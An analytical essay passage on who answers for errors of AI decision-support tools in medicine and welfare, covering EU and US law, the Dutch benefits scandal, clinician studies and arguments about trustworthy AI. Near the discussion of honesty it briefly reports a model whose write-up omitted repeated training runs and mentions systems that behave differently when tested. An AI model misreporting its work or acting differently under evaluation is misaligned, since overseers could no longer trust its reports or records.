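We can use an error rate to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but not what kind. *Trustworthy AI* argues that this matters more for machines than for people, because machines are prone to what it calls "strange error". For example, after researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. We have a fair idea of what mistakes a tired radiologist might make, but not what mistakes software might make. So an AI that is right 990 times in 1,000 does not necessarily give better grounds for belief than an oncologist who is right 950 times.

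The panda error came from deliberate tampering, unlike most diagnostic errors. But the paper plausibly concludes that some harms will be unforeseeable, and that patients need restitution that does not depend on finding someone to blame.

Advocates of shared accountability can accept this. As with the false alarms in Matthias's example, the developer can answer for the error rate it chose to accept, and the hospital can answer for whether it had arranged to compensate harmed patients. A strange error also becomes foreseeable once someone has recorded it and warned other hospitals, so a patient harmed by the same error later can ask who knew about the earlier case.

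### Reasons not to measure

In principle, a hospital can't avoid accountability by failing to measure its tool's precision, because people are required to find out what they reasonably can about the risks. Hospital B had the scans and the biopsy results, so it should answer for the 14% precision whether or not anyone calculated it. Without this requirement, a hospital that never measured precision would have less to explain than one that measured it, found a problem and carried on.

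Many hospitals do not fully check the machine learning models they use. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that among hospitals using machine learning, the share that reported evaluating the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that reported assessing bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, only 58.1% reported evaluating and monitoring models after introducing them. Because hospitals reported on themselves, these figures may overstate how much they check. The figures also do not show whether the other hospitals were unwilling or unable to check.

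Lack of resources is probably one reason some hospitals don't evaluate their models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. It would be unfair to treat a small rural hospital like a large one that has analysts but chooses not to evaluate its models. For small hospitals, the duty to evaluate should fall mainly on the developer, which can pool results from all its customers.

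A hospital that cannot measure a tool's error rate can still tell patients and staff that the rate is unknown. Few hospitals will want to admit this, and developers have little reason to publish figures that would reduce their sales. Someone outside these organisations therefore needs the power to demand the figures and act when there are none.

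## What laws and institutions now require

In the European Union, the power to demand reliability figures comes mainly from the AI Act of 2024. The Act calls a system's developer its "provider" and sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most diagnostic software will count as high-risk because EU law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Systems for certain listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or sorting emergency patients by urgency, will also count as high-risk.

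Article 15 of the Act requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, also requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and information about the data used to train and test it.

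These rules would have helped Hospital B, where the cancer-detection tool's precision fell from 47% to 14%. The developer could foresee that precision would fall wherever cancer was rarer, so a brochure giving only the 47% figure would probably break Article 13. But neither article requires providers to report a specific metric. A developer could declare 89% accuracy, which barely changed between the two hospitals, and leave the hospital to ask about false alarms. The instructions also go to the deployer, so patients may never see them.

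### Oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the provider if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

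The Act does not set a minimum time per case. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist, give her full power to override the system, and allow her two minutes per scan. An inspector might say she lacked "support", but the word is vague enough for the hospital to dispute this.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists them as public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to price life and health insurance. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something does go wrong. The duty applies to the listed uses, such as a benefits office's scoring system, and not to medical devices as such, so a public hospital would not have to assess its scan reader.

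### A later start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
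|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, insurance pricing and courts | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on another extension.

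The exemption for existing systems covers every copy of the same type and model. If a developer sells one copy of a scan-reading system in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. This gives developers a reason to leave old designs alone. A company that discovers its system misreads one type of tumour might hesitate to rebuild it if the new version would have to meet all the requirements.

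The amendments also allow the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 13 to 15 for some regulated products, but only where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. Those decisions will partly determine how much the AI Act adds for medical devices.

The training requirement is also weaker. Deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent. The change therefore matters most for others who handle the output, such as a nurse who receives an alert but does not formally oversee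 the system.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay leaves those demands in place. Patients have the opposite reason to be dissatisfied, since rules that the EU still considers necessary will apply to medical devices a year later than planned.

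### Who pays for an injury

Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, not to the injured patient. She can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and some other losses caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless.

The directive states that software is a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control. The patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

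- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence or if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent such harm.
- The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

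The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

It is less clear when a diagnostic system counts as defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which for a scan reader does not mean never making errors. The family of the deferential radiologist's patient would probably have to show more than the fact that the system missed a tumour. They might show that it missed far more cancers than its instructions declared, or that the developer knew of a weakness and did not mention it. The declared error rate would be central evidence in both arguments. But a developer cannot protect itself just by declaring a very high error rate, because the directive's preamble states that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

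The presumption based on broken safety rules will also be weaker at first, because Article 15 will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a family would have to rely on a breach of the existing rules for medical devices.

If a doctor's mistake contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation for harm the defect caused. It can then try to recover part of the money from others. This fits Kiener's view that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. But a hospital that only uses a product is not its manufacturer, so if Hospital B displayed the wrong precision figure beside a sound product, the woman with the punctured lung would need a negligence claim under national law.

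In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The directive would have covered some harms that product liability does not, such as discrimination without physical injury. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

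People harmed through decision support lost less than this suggests, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the harmful decision. The Commission reasoned that a court could trace such harm to the person, so the claimant needed no special help. The deferential radiologist's case shows the flaw in that reasoning. A court can easily establish that he decided against a biopsy, but to judge whether he was negligent, it needs to know how reliable the system was, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

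### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. For medical software, the main federal question is whether a product counts as a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must regulate. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

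Software that reads medical scans fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it. A program that recommends drugs from a patient's records and published guidelines may be exempt. For the fourth condition, the FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe the program's logic, the data behind it, validation results and any known limits. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

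The exemption in effect shifts checking from the regulator to the doctor. This is reasonable if she can compare a recommendation with a guideline she knows, but riskier if she can read the program's stated reasons and cannot tell how often it applies them wrongly. She may lack that information because exempt developers do not have to submit error rates to the FDA.

State laws add duties for particular users. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and let the state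 inspect the tool. A 2025 Texas law applies to individual practitioners, who may use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it produces and tell patients they are using it.

California's law divides accountability better than Texas's. The insurer chooses the tool and has thousands of outcomes to study, so it can find an error rate that no single doctor could. The Texas law relies on the practitioner to catch errors one record at a time, which risks making her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over them.

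### Who answered for the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model that the tax administration used in the 2010s to score benefit applications. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but did not receive the reasons for the scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Families accused of fraud or of small administrative errors often had to repay all the benefit they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

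The model was only one cause. Some of the families came under suspicion through other investigations, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule would have ruined people however they were selected. But the model helped determine which families officials examined, and it left the officials unable to see that they might be discriminating.

A parliamentary committee published its report on what had happened, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, including in the risk model. The state set up a compensation scheme that pays recognised victims at least €30,000. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed the families.

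So the state was held to account as an organisation, but individuals much less so. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. Mark Rutte resigned as prime minister but went on to lead the next government. The fine passed from one part of the state to another. This is an example of the problem of many hands. The families did receive an official account of what had gone wrong and a right to compensation, which blaming one caseworker would not have given them.

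A similar scoring system would be high-risk under the AI Act. Its deployer would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, monitor the system and tell applicants about it. But a public authority that has such a system in use before December 2027 and does not redesign it may not have to meet these duties until August 2030.

### What clinicians say about responsibility

Clinicians in several countries have described working without clear rules. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff at eight institutions. None knew of any Jordanian law on clinical AI. A psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation, but could not say whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too. A cardiologist thought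 that if he overrode the system and it proved right, others would ask why he had ignored it, and that if he followed it and it proved wrong, he would still be responsible.

An intensive-care nurse said she would find it hard to object if a doctor gave an order based on an AI recommendation she thought was wrong, because "nurses carry risk but not authority". Article 26 of the EU AI Act might not help a nurse in her position, since its requirement to give people authority covers only those assigned to oversee the system.

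Several participants wanted separate, defined responsibilities for developers, institutions and clinicians, with legal protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on validated systems. Many said that without such rules they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. Some had used related tools but others were imagining future ones, so the interviews cannot show what participants would do when a real system disagreed with them. The interviews also cannot show how a Jordanian court would rule, because they only record what staff believe about the law.

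Dutch clinicians, who already work under EU rules for medical devices, expressed similar doubts. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. Most of the clinicians said they could not assess a system themselves and had to trust its developers or the bodies that approve it. Some of the experts said they too sometimes struggled to understand how a system worked.

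One expert suspected that most doctors who see a system's overall performance score assume it applies to all their patients, when the system may predict much better for some groups than for others. Article 13's duty to provide instructions includes a provision on specific groups that addresses this, but only if doctors read and understand the figures. A clinician also described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. That may be a sensible way to explore a system, but the developer's error rates assume true inputs. If the clinician acted on the result, it would be hard to hold the developer to those rates.

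The 16 participants were recruited through professional contacts and LinkedIn searches, and 18 of the 26 invited clinicians declined. Mingels and colleagues warn that the sample may consist largely of enthusiasts. The original interviews asked clinicians what information they wanted, not how they thought responsibility should be divided, so the findings on responsibility come from passing remarks.

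In a Norwegian survey, *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) asked 64 staff and 129 patients about AI in clinical neurophysiology, which tests nerves, muscles and the brain. 70% of staff and 54% of patients were worried about unclear responsibility when something goes wrong. Both groups strongly agreed that health professionals should keep the final decision.

Of the patients who replied, 86% trusted public healthcare providers to store and use health data securely, lawfully and ethically when training AI, while 72% trusted universities, 23% trusted private providers and 11% trusted commercial suppliers. Staff gave similar answers. A patient could distrust a company with her records and still believe that its product reads scans accurately. Only 11% of the invited patients replied, and Norwegians have unusually high trust in public institutions, so the percentages may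 not hold elsewhere.

Dunker and colleagues write that legal frameworks in every country already place final responsibility on a human. The worries of their own respondents and of the Jordanian staff suggest that this is not enough. A doctor who knows that some human is responsible still doesn't know whether the hospital and the developer will share responsibility with her.

### Borrowed trust

People who cannot assess a system often ask who vouches for it. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), Rai, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 80 people in the United States about tools that use data from phones and wearable devices to infer a person's mental or physical state. The interviewees were 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians, 20 developers and 20 adolescents, most of whom had a condition such as autism or anxiety. Twenty-two said they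 would trust results that agreed with other sources they trusted, such as their own doctor. One clinician reported that patients hesitated over tools from Google or Amazon but asked no questions about one from the federal Department of Veterans Affairs.

Rai and colleagues think people without the time or expertise to evaluate a tool can rationally rely on a party they trust, as long as that party has really evaluated it. A senior nurse in the Jordanian study said she would trust a tool if her hospital had verified it. But her hospital might be relying on a regulator, and the regulator on the developer's figures. A nurse who took her hospital's purchase of the Epic Sepsis Model as proof that the model was reliable would have been wrong. Rai and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up review boards to vet such tools before use.

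Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a proposed system for interpreting babies' heartbeats during labour. The clinicians cared little about what type of institution developed it. They wanted accuracy, openness about how it was developed, and evidence that it improved outcomes. They expected to keep final responsibility themselves, and one obstetrician said that nobody could defend a decision in court by saying the computer had approved it.

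The English participants may have felt more able to judge the evidence than patients or nurses do. They were also discussing a system none of them had used, and what people say they would need to trust a tool is weak evidence of what would persuade them on a busy ward.

### How the rules compare with the philosophers' proposals

Lang and colleagues propose that developers should foresee and correct errors, while hospitals should explain them and answer for the harm. EU law matches the developers' half of this scheme fairly well. Articles 13 and 15 require developers to test for errors and disclose them, and other parts of the Act require developers to monitor their systems after sale and fix faults. Article 26 requires hospitals to do the reporting that the scheme depends on. The 2026 amendments loosened the monitoring rules slightly by replacing a planned compulsory template for developers'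 monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by September 2027.

After an injury, product liability law puts the cost of a defect on the developer, whereas Lang and colleagues expect the hospital and its staff to answer to the patient. The two approaches can work together, since a family may want both money from the company and an honest conversation with the doctor. But the directive provides only for the money and any evidence a court orders the company to disclose.

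The rules fall furthest short on explanation. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only for the uses it lists. Someone refused a public benefit on the advice of a high-risk system could invoke this right. It would not cover the radiologist's patient, because his system is classed as high-risk as a medical device and not as a listed use. She would depend on national medical law and on her hospital's willingness to explain the decision.

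The Act also requires less of hospitals than they should do according to the argument from reliability information. They must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the developer largely determines what they have to measure. If the instructions did not include a local check of precision, Hospital B could follow them exactly and never calculate the 14%. California already requires insurers to review how their tools perform in use, and a similar duty for hospitals would close much of this gap.

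## The argument that systems need not be morally trustworthy

EU law places its duties on developers and deployers. The European Commission's expert group had gone further in its 2019 guidelines, which called for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) accepts that people can trust the organisations but argues that no one can properly trust AI itself. Dorsch and Deroy agree, and add that decision support systems do not need to be morally trustworthy.

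The second claim needs its own argument, because showing that AI cannot be morally trustworthy is not enough to justify using it. If a system could not be morally trustworthy but was too dangerous to use without that quality, we should keep it out of hospitals and child-welfare offices altogether.

### Ryan's three accounts of trust

Ryan tests AI against rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. On all three, someone who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not. Ryan thinks AI can meet these conditions and treats any lack of competence as mainly an engineering problem. The accounts differ over motive and over whether a failure can amount to betrayal.

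| Account | What the person who trusts expects | Can failure be betrayal? | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | The other party will probably perform, whatever its motive | No | Qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Good will towards her will move the other party to perform | Yes | Fails, because AI feels nothing about who is counting on it |
| Normative | The other party will do what it ought to do | Yes | Fails, because AI cannot be responsible for what it does |

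Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to explain why the rational account describes reliance and not trust. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can reasonably predict that he will continue. If he stopped, he would disappoint them but not betray them, because they never trusted him.

Researchers in Lee and See's tradition could accept this and still use "trust" for both. The example doesn't show that they are wrong about what machines can do.

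On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that AI cannot be moved in this way because it has no conscious feelings, and so its decisions do not matter to it. This is hard to reconcile with his view that people can trust organisations, since a hospital has no feelings either. Ryan mentions the view that trusting an organisation just means trusting its members, which would remove the difficulty. But if an organisation can itself have commitments to people, as others hold, then trust does not always require feelings, and AI's lack of them does not by itself rule out trusting it.

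Ryan's argument is stronger under the normative account, which requires the trusted party to be an appropriate target of blame. A hospital can be an appropriate target because it can explain itself, compensate people and change its policies in response to criticism. Ryan contrasts this with the philosopher Herman Tavani's imaginary robot chauffeur, which refuses to run a red light when its owner's wife needs to reach a hospital. The owner feels let down, but even Tavani, who is more open to trusting machines, thinks accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair because its programming left it no free choice.

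*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and recommends the term "reliable AI" instead. It notes that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, made a similar suggestion in 2019. It also warns that patients who come to rely on AI in place of doctors may lose opportunities for trusting relationships. That loss should be smaller in decision support, where the patient still has a doctor.

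### Doing right for the right reasons

Dorsch and Deroy start from the common view that trustworthiness is reliability plus an extra factor. They think the rival proposals for that factor all involve a moral judgement about the trusted party, and they identify the factor as doing the right thing for the right reasons. A trustworthy data scientist, for example, makes sure her data represent the population because she wants to avoid bias.

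1. An agent is morally trustworthy only if it is reliable and does the right thing for the right reasons.
2. Acting for the right reasons means being guided by moral norms, which is more than following rules.
3. To be guided by a norm, an agent must either feel its pull or understand it as a norm.
4. Current AI can do neither.
5. So current AI cannot be morally trustworthy.

Premise 3 comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who proposed in 1990 that two mental systems make normative behaviour possible. One is emotional. When two dogs meet on neutral ground, for example, their emotions motivate them to go through an elaborate ritual that evolved to coordinate their behaviour, though they have not decided to follow it. The other system is conceptual and depends on language. It lets humans represent a norm as a norm, so that they can decide to follow it or judge that it does not fit the case.

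A child who chooses not to steal because stealing is wrong is guided by a norm. Jupiter is not guided by the laws of physics in this sense, although it never breaks them. Dorsch and Deroy think an AI system updating itself by its operating rules is closer to Jupiter than to the child.

Premise 1 works better as a definition of moral trustworthiness than as a claim about all trust. On Russell Hardin's account, which Dorsch and Deroy cite, we trust people who have made our interests part of their own. A shopkeeper who wants our business for the next 20 years might do that purely out of self-interest. But Dorsch and Deroy need only the definition, because their conclusion concerns only moral trustworthiness. As Dorsch and Moll point out, that conclusion still allows for AI that is epistemically trustworthy.

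The case for premise 3 has a gap. Dorsch and Deroy introduce Gibbard's two systems as sufficient for normative behaviour, which would mean that anything with the right emotions or concepts can be guided by norms. To exclude AI, they need the converse, that nothing that lacks both can be guided by norms. They assert this but give no separate argument for it.

Premise 4 is plainly true of the AFST, which is a statistical model. It is less obvious for language models, which can state a norm, explain its purpose and argue that it does not apply to a particular case. They may do this without understanding anything. But since Gibbard ties the conceptual system to language, Dorsch and Deroy need more argument to show that a language model lacks this system than to show that the AFST does. They set a stricter condition for emotion, which they think requires a body that regulates its own metabolism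 to survive, although they concede in a note that a machine could in theory carry out such functions.

Dorsch and Deroy also accept that AI might one day acquire the kind of self-knowledge it now lacks, so their first argument may not always apply. Dorsch lists a forthcoming paper in *John's Research* titled "Why AI Cannot Be a Bona Fide Moral Agent (Yet)". Dorsch and Deroy intend their second argument to hold even for a machine with a conscience.

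### A perfectly moral adviser

One way developers might try to make the AFST more moral is to let it correct its moral mistakes, for example by learning to discount the retaliation reports that can inflate a family's score. Dorsch and Deroy reply that this would only make it more reliable, since it already adjusts its predictions in response to error. To add something distinctively moral, developers would have to give it the ability to act for the right reasons, which Dorsch and Deroy argue would not help either.

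1. Decision support makes people vulnerable because the user may follow wrong advice or reject right advice.
2. Moral trustworthiness would therefore reduce this vulnerability only if it helped the user tell right advice from wrong.
3. It would not help with this, except through explanations that a system without moral capacities could also give.
4. Information about reliability does help, and developers can supply it when the system has learned from cases with known answers.
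5. So decision support systems need not be morally trustworthy, and communicating their reliability is enough.

To support premise 3, they imagine replacing the AFST with a perfectly moral person who gives the screener a score for each family. She cannot learn from her conscience which facts predict abuse, and an amoral expert who knew its causes might score families more accurately. A screener who receives a score of 15 out of 20 from the moral adviser still has to work out whether it is accurate.

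The adviser could say which norm lay behind the score, such as "Good parents ought not to have criminal records". This might help the screener decide whether to accept it. But software could highlight a parent's criminal record without grasping any norm. Reporting an emotion would be even less useful. If the screener learned that the adviser had felt fear rather than sadness, she would still have to find out what had caused it, and software could report the cause directly.

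Dorsch and Deroy use a haircut to explain why people value moral trustworthiness at all. If you ask your partner, who has never cut anyone's hair, to cut yours, you can't call them reliable because they have no track record. But you know they care how you would feel about a careless job, so you go ahead. Moral trustworthiness substitutes for the missing record, and this often works because well-meaning people take care. A system that developers have tested on thousands of cases already has a record, so it doesn't need that substitute.

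This is a good argument for routine cases. Suppose two advisers have each scored 10,000 similar families and been right 80% of the time, but only one of them cares about the children. Knowing which one cares gives the screener no reason to expect her to be right more than 80% of the time on ordinary cases, because any benefit of her care already shows in her record.

But a record is evidence mainly about the conditions in which it was compiled. Potter's employer has a perfect record with his female staff, but that record might end the day the law changed. They can judge from his motives how he would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Dorsch and Deroy, following Goldman, themselves define reliability partly by success in such situations, so an agent's moral character can be evidence of its reliability. This makes no difference to the AFST, which calculates in the same way whether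 or not anyone is testing it, but it could matter for a system that behaved differently when it detected a test.

Honesty also complicates premise 3. A perfectly moral adviser would tell the screener when she was guessing or had never seen a family like this one, which would help the screener decide which scores to doubt. Dorsch and Deroy could reply that software can display its uncertainty without being honest. That works for the AFST, because outsiders can calculate and check that uncertainty. It works less well when a system reports on its own performance. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out repeated training runs that an honest researcher would have mentioned. Premise 3 therefore holds only if someone else can check what the system reports.

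Premise 4 also claims too much, because the F1 score that Dorsch and Deroy recommend does not show which family's result to doubt, and the main experiment they cite found better calibration but not more accurate decisions. These problems weaken the claim that communicating reliability is enough, but they are not by themselves a reason to want a moral machine.

### Being wronged by a correct score

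According to Dorsch and Deroy, the relevant vulnerability would disappear if users always followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. But people can be wronged even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a county feeds a mother's confidential therapy notes into a screening tool. The tool correctly predicts that her child is at risk, and the screener rightly decides to investigate. The county has still wronged the mother by using the notes. Similarly, even if the hiring system correctly predicted that April, the rejected job applicant, would soon leave for a better job, the company would wrong her if the prediction depended on her race.

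Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge in a note two kinds of vulnerability, one related to competence at a task and the other to ethical norms. In their second argument, they count only the first kind. Perfect calibration would not help the mother, because the screener was right to believe the score.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that letting AI make certain decisions could also wrong people by denying them "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe one another as persons. Someone whom a court sentences to life in prison, or whom an insurer refuses a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who shares human vulnerability and takes on the moral weight of the decision. Susienka thinks this would hold even if AI became accurate and unbiased, so the concern goes beyond holding somebody accountable for mistakes.

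Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands, but it doesn't follow that the system has to be moral. A machine with a conscience might refuse to read the therapy notes, but the county can withhold them, and a law can require the county to do so. Susienka's argument requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. In decision support, the screener or doctor already fills that role, as long as she does more than approve the system's output.

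The argument can be repaired by changing its conclusion. Decision support systems need not be morally trustworthy if the people who build and use them are, and if others can hold those people to account. Communicating reliability is then only part of what is needed. Dorsch lists a forthcoming paper with Moll and Deroy, "Why We Need Epistemically, Not Morally, Trustworthy AI", whose subtitle refers to "the Need for Collective Accountability". The 2024 paper did not include collective accountability in what it described as sufficient.

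*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) makes accountability even more basic, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for simple instruments. Someone who finds an old thermometer can test it in ice water and boiling water and then reasonably believe what it shows, even if its maker has gone out of business. But a screener cannot test the AFST before using it, so she needs someone to accept responsibility for its scores.

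### Where nobody knows the right answer

Dorsch and Deroy have in mind machine learning systems that support human decisions in medium- to high-stakes settings, and they restrict their second argument to those that have learned from data with a "ground truth", meaning a known right answer for each case. A scan reader is a good example, because biopsies show which of its past results were right. Without known answers there is no track record, which leaves the same gap as in the haircut example.

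Dorsch and Deroy claim that there need be no gap between what users know and what they ought to know. For the AFST, their main example, this holds at best for predictions of later involvement with child-welfare services, because the outcome recorded in the tool's data is that involvement and not whether a child was in danger.

Other decisions may involve no hidden fact for a system to get right. A governor considering clemency has to judge whether a prisoner deserves mercy, and a patient may have to weigh a longer life against severe side effects. Nobody can calculate an error rate for such judgements as a hospital can for tumour detection. General-purpose language models raise a different problem, because people can ask them for advice on many tasks that nobody has tested them on.

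Dorsch and Deroy consider whether moral trustworthiness might justify using AI in novel situations, much as it justifies the haircut. They reject the idea because it would mean using a system without the required training, which they consider bad engineering and a breach of ethical codes. They are right about a cancer detector trained without any examples of cancer. But novelty comes in degrees. Hospital B's tool had a track record, though it came from a population in which cancer was five times as common. If hospitals had to avoid all novelty, they could never install a system anywhere new.

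The hospital can close most of this gap by testing the tool on its own patients. Until the results arrive, staff have to trust somebody's judgement that the tool is good enough to try. They can trust the developer's engineers and the hospital's managers, who can explain their reasons.

### Does the word matter?

Dorsch and Deroy propose that scientists and officials call something "trustworthy" only when they mean more than "reliable". In "this scan reader is trustworthy because it misses few cancers", for example, "reliable" could replace "trustworthy" with no loss of meaning, so the writer should use "reliable". The rule is meant to discourage people from making moral judgements about software. Dorsch and Deroy answer critics who find the point trivial by arguing that calling AI trustworthy spreads misinformation and could lead people to mistrust science.

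Dorsch and Deroy's substitution test permits more uses of "trustworthy" than they seem to want. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that in European policy "trustworthy AI" covers transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight as well as reliable performance. An international technical standard similarly defines trustworthiness as an ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". If an official replaced "trustworthy" with "reliable" in a guideline about privacy, the guideline would lose part of its meaning, so the test allows her to keep the word even though she is not attributing moral reasons to software. To rule out her usage, Dorsch and Deroy would have to reserve "trustworthy" for moral agents.

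A more practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from developers and users. Ryan argues that the label inappropriately raises AI's status and lets the people behind it disown what they designed. He rejects Matthias's claim that it would be unfair to hold developers responsible for what a learning machine does, because any company that puts a product on the market has a duty to make sure it is safe. This duty may make companies more cautious, and he thinks they should be. Technology and Society's *AI vs “AI”* describes the sales talk he has in mind, in which a company boasts that its system can drive your car, then says after a crash that you should have been paying attention, or that the system learned things beyond its makers' control.

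Other philosophers make the same complaint about "responsible AI", a label that Chinese and Indian guidelines have used. They fear that users who take such labels literally will feel betrayed by a product when it fails, and will overlook the developer who neglected to test it. Companies might also design software to seem more human, because people tend to trust it more when it does. These critics acknowledge that the danger is speculative, but think avoiding it would take little effort. Officials could ask companies to be trustworthy *about* AI, since companies can deserve to be called trustworthy.

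There is little evidence on whether the wording shifts responsibility. In Dorsch and Deroy's experiment on driving aids, the label's estimated effect on how accountable participants held the AI was between −0.05 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval), so a large effect is unlikely. But participants rated only the AI's accountability and blame, so the experiment could not have detected whether the label led them to blame the manufacturer less without blaming the AI more.

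Grading AI products with labels may matter more than choosing between the words "trustworthiness" and "reliability". *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that people judged unlabelled products about the same as products with an intermediate trustworthiness label. If labelling were voluntary, a developer whose product would earn the lowest grade could therefore do better by leaving the label off. Calling the grades "reliability" would probably not remove that incentive, but requiring every developer to display their product's grade would.

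Companies can also escape blame without anyone calling their products trustworthy, as in the accidents Elish studied. Calling the equipment "reliable" would not have drawn attention to the managers and manufacturers behind it.

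## The case for moral trust in the systems themselves

Ryan, Dorsch and Deroy set a standard for trustworthiness that a system could meet only if it had feelings, grasped norms or deserved blame. Few of their critics claim that current AI meets it. Most argue that it is the wrong standard for a machine, but that reliability is too low a standard for one that advises on people's lives.

### Obligations that come from a function

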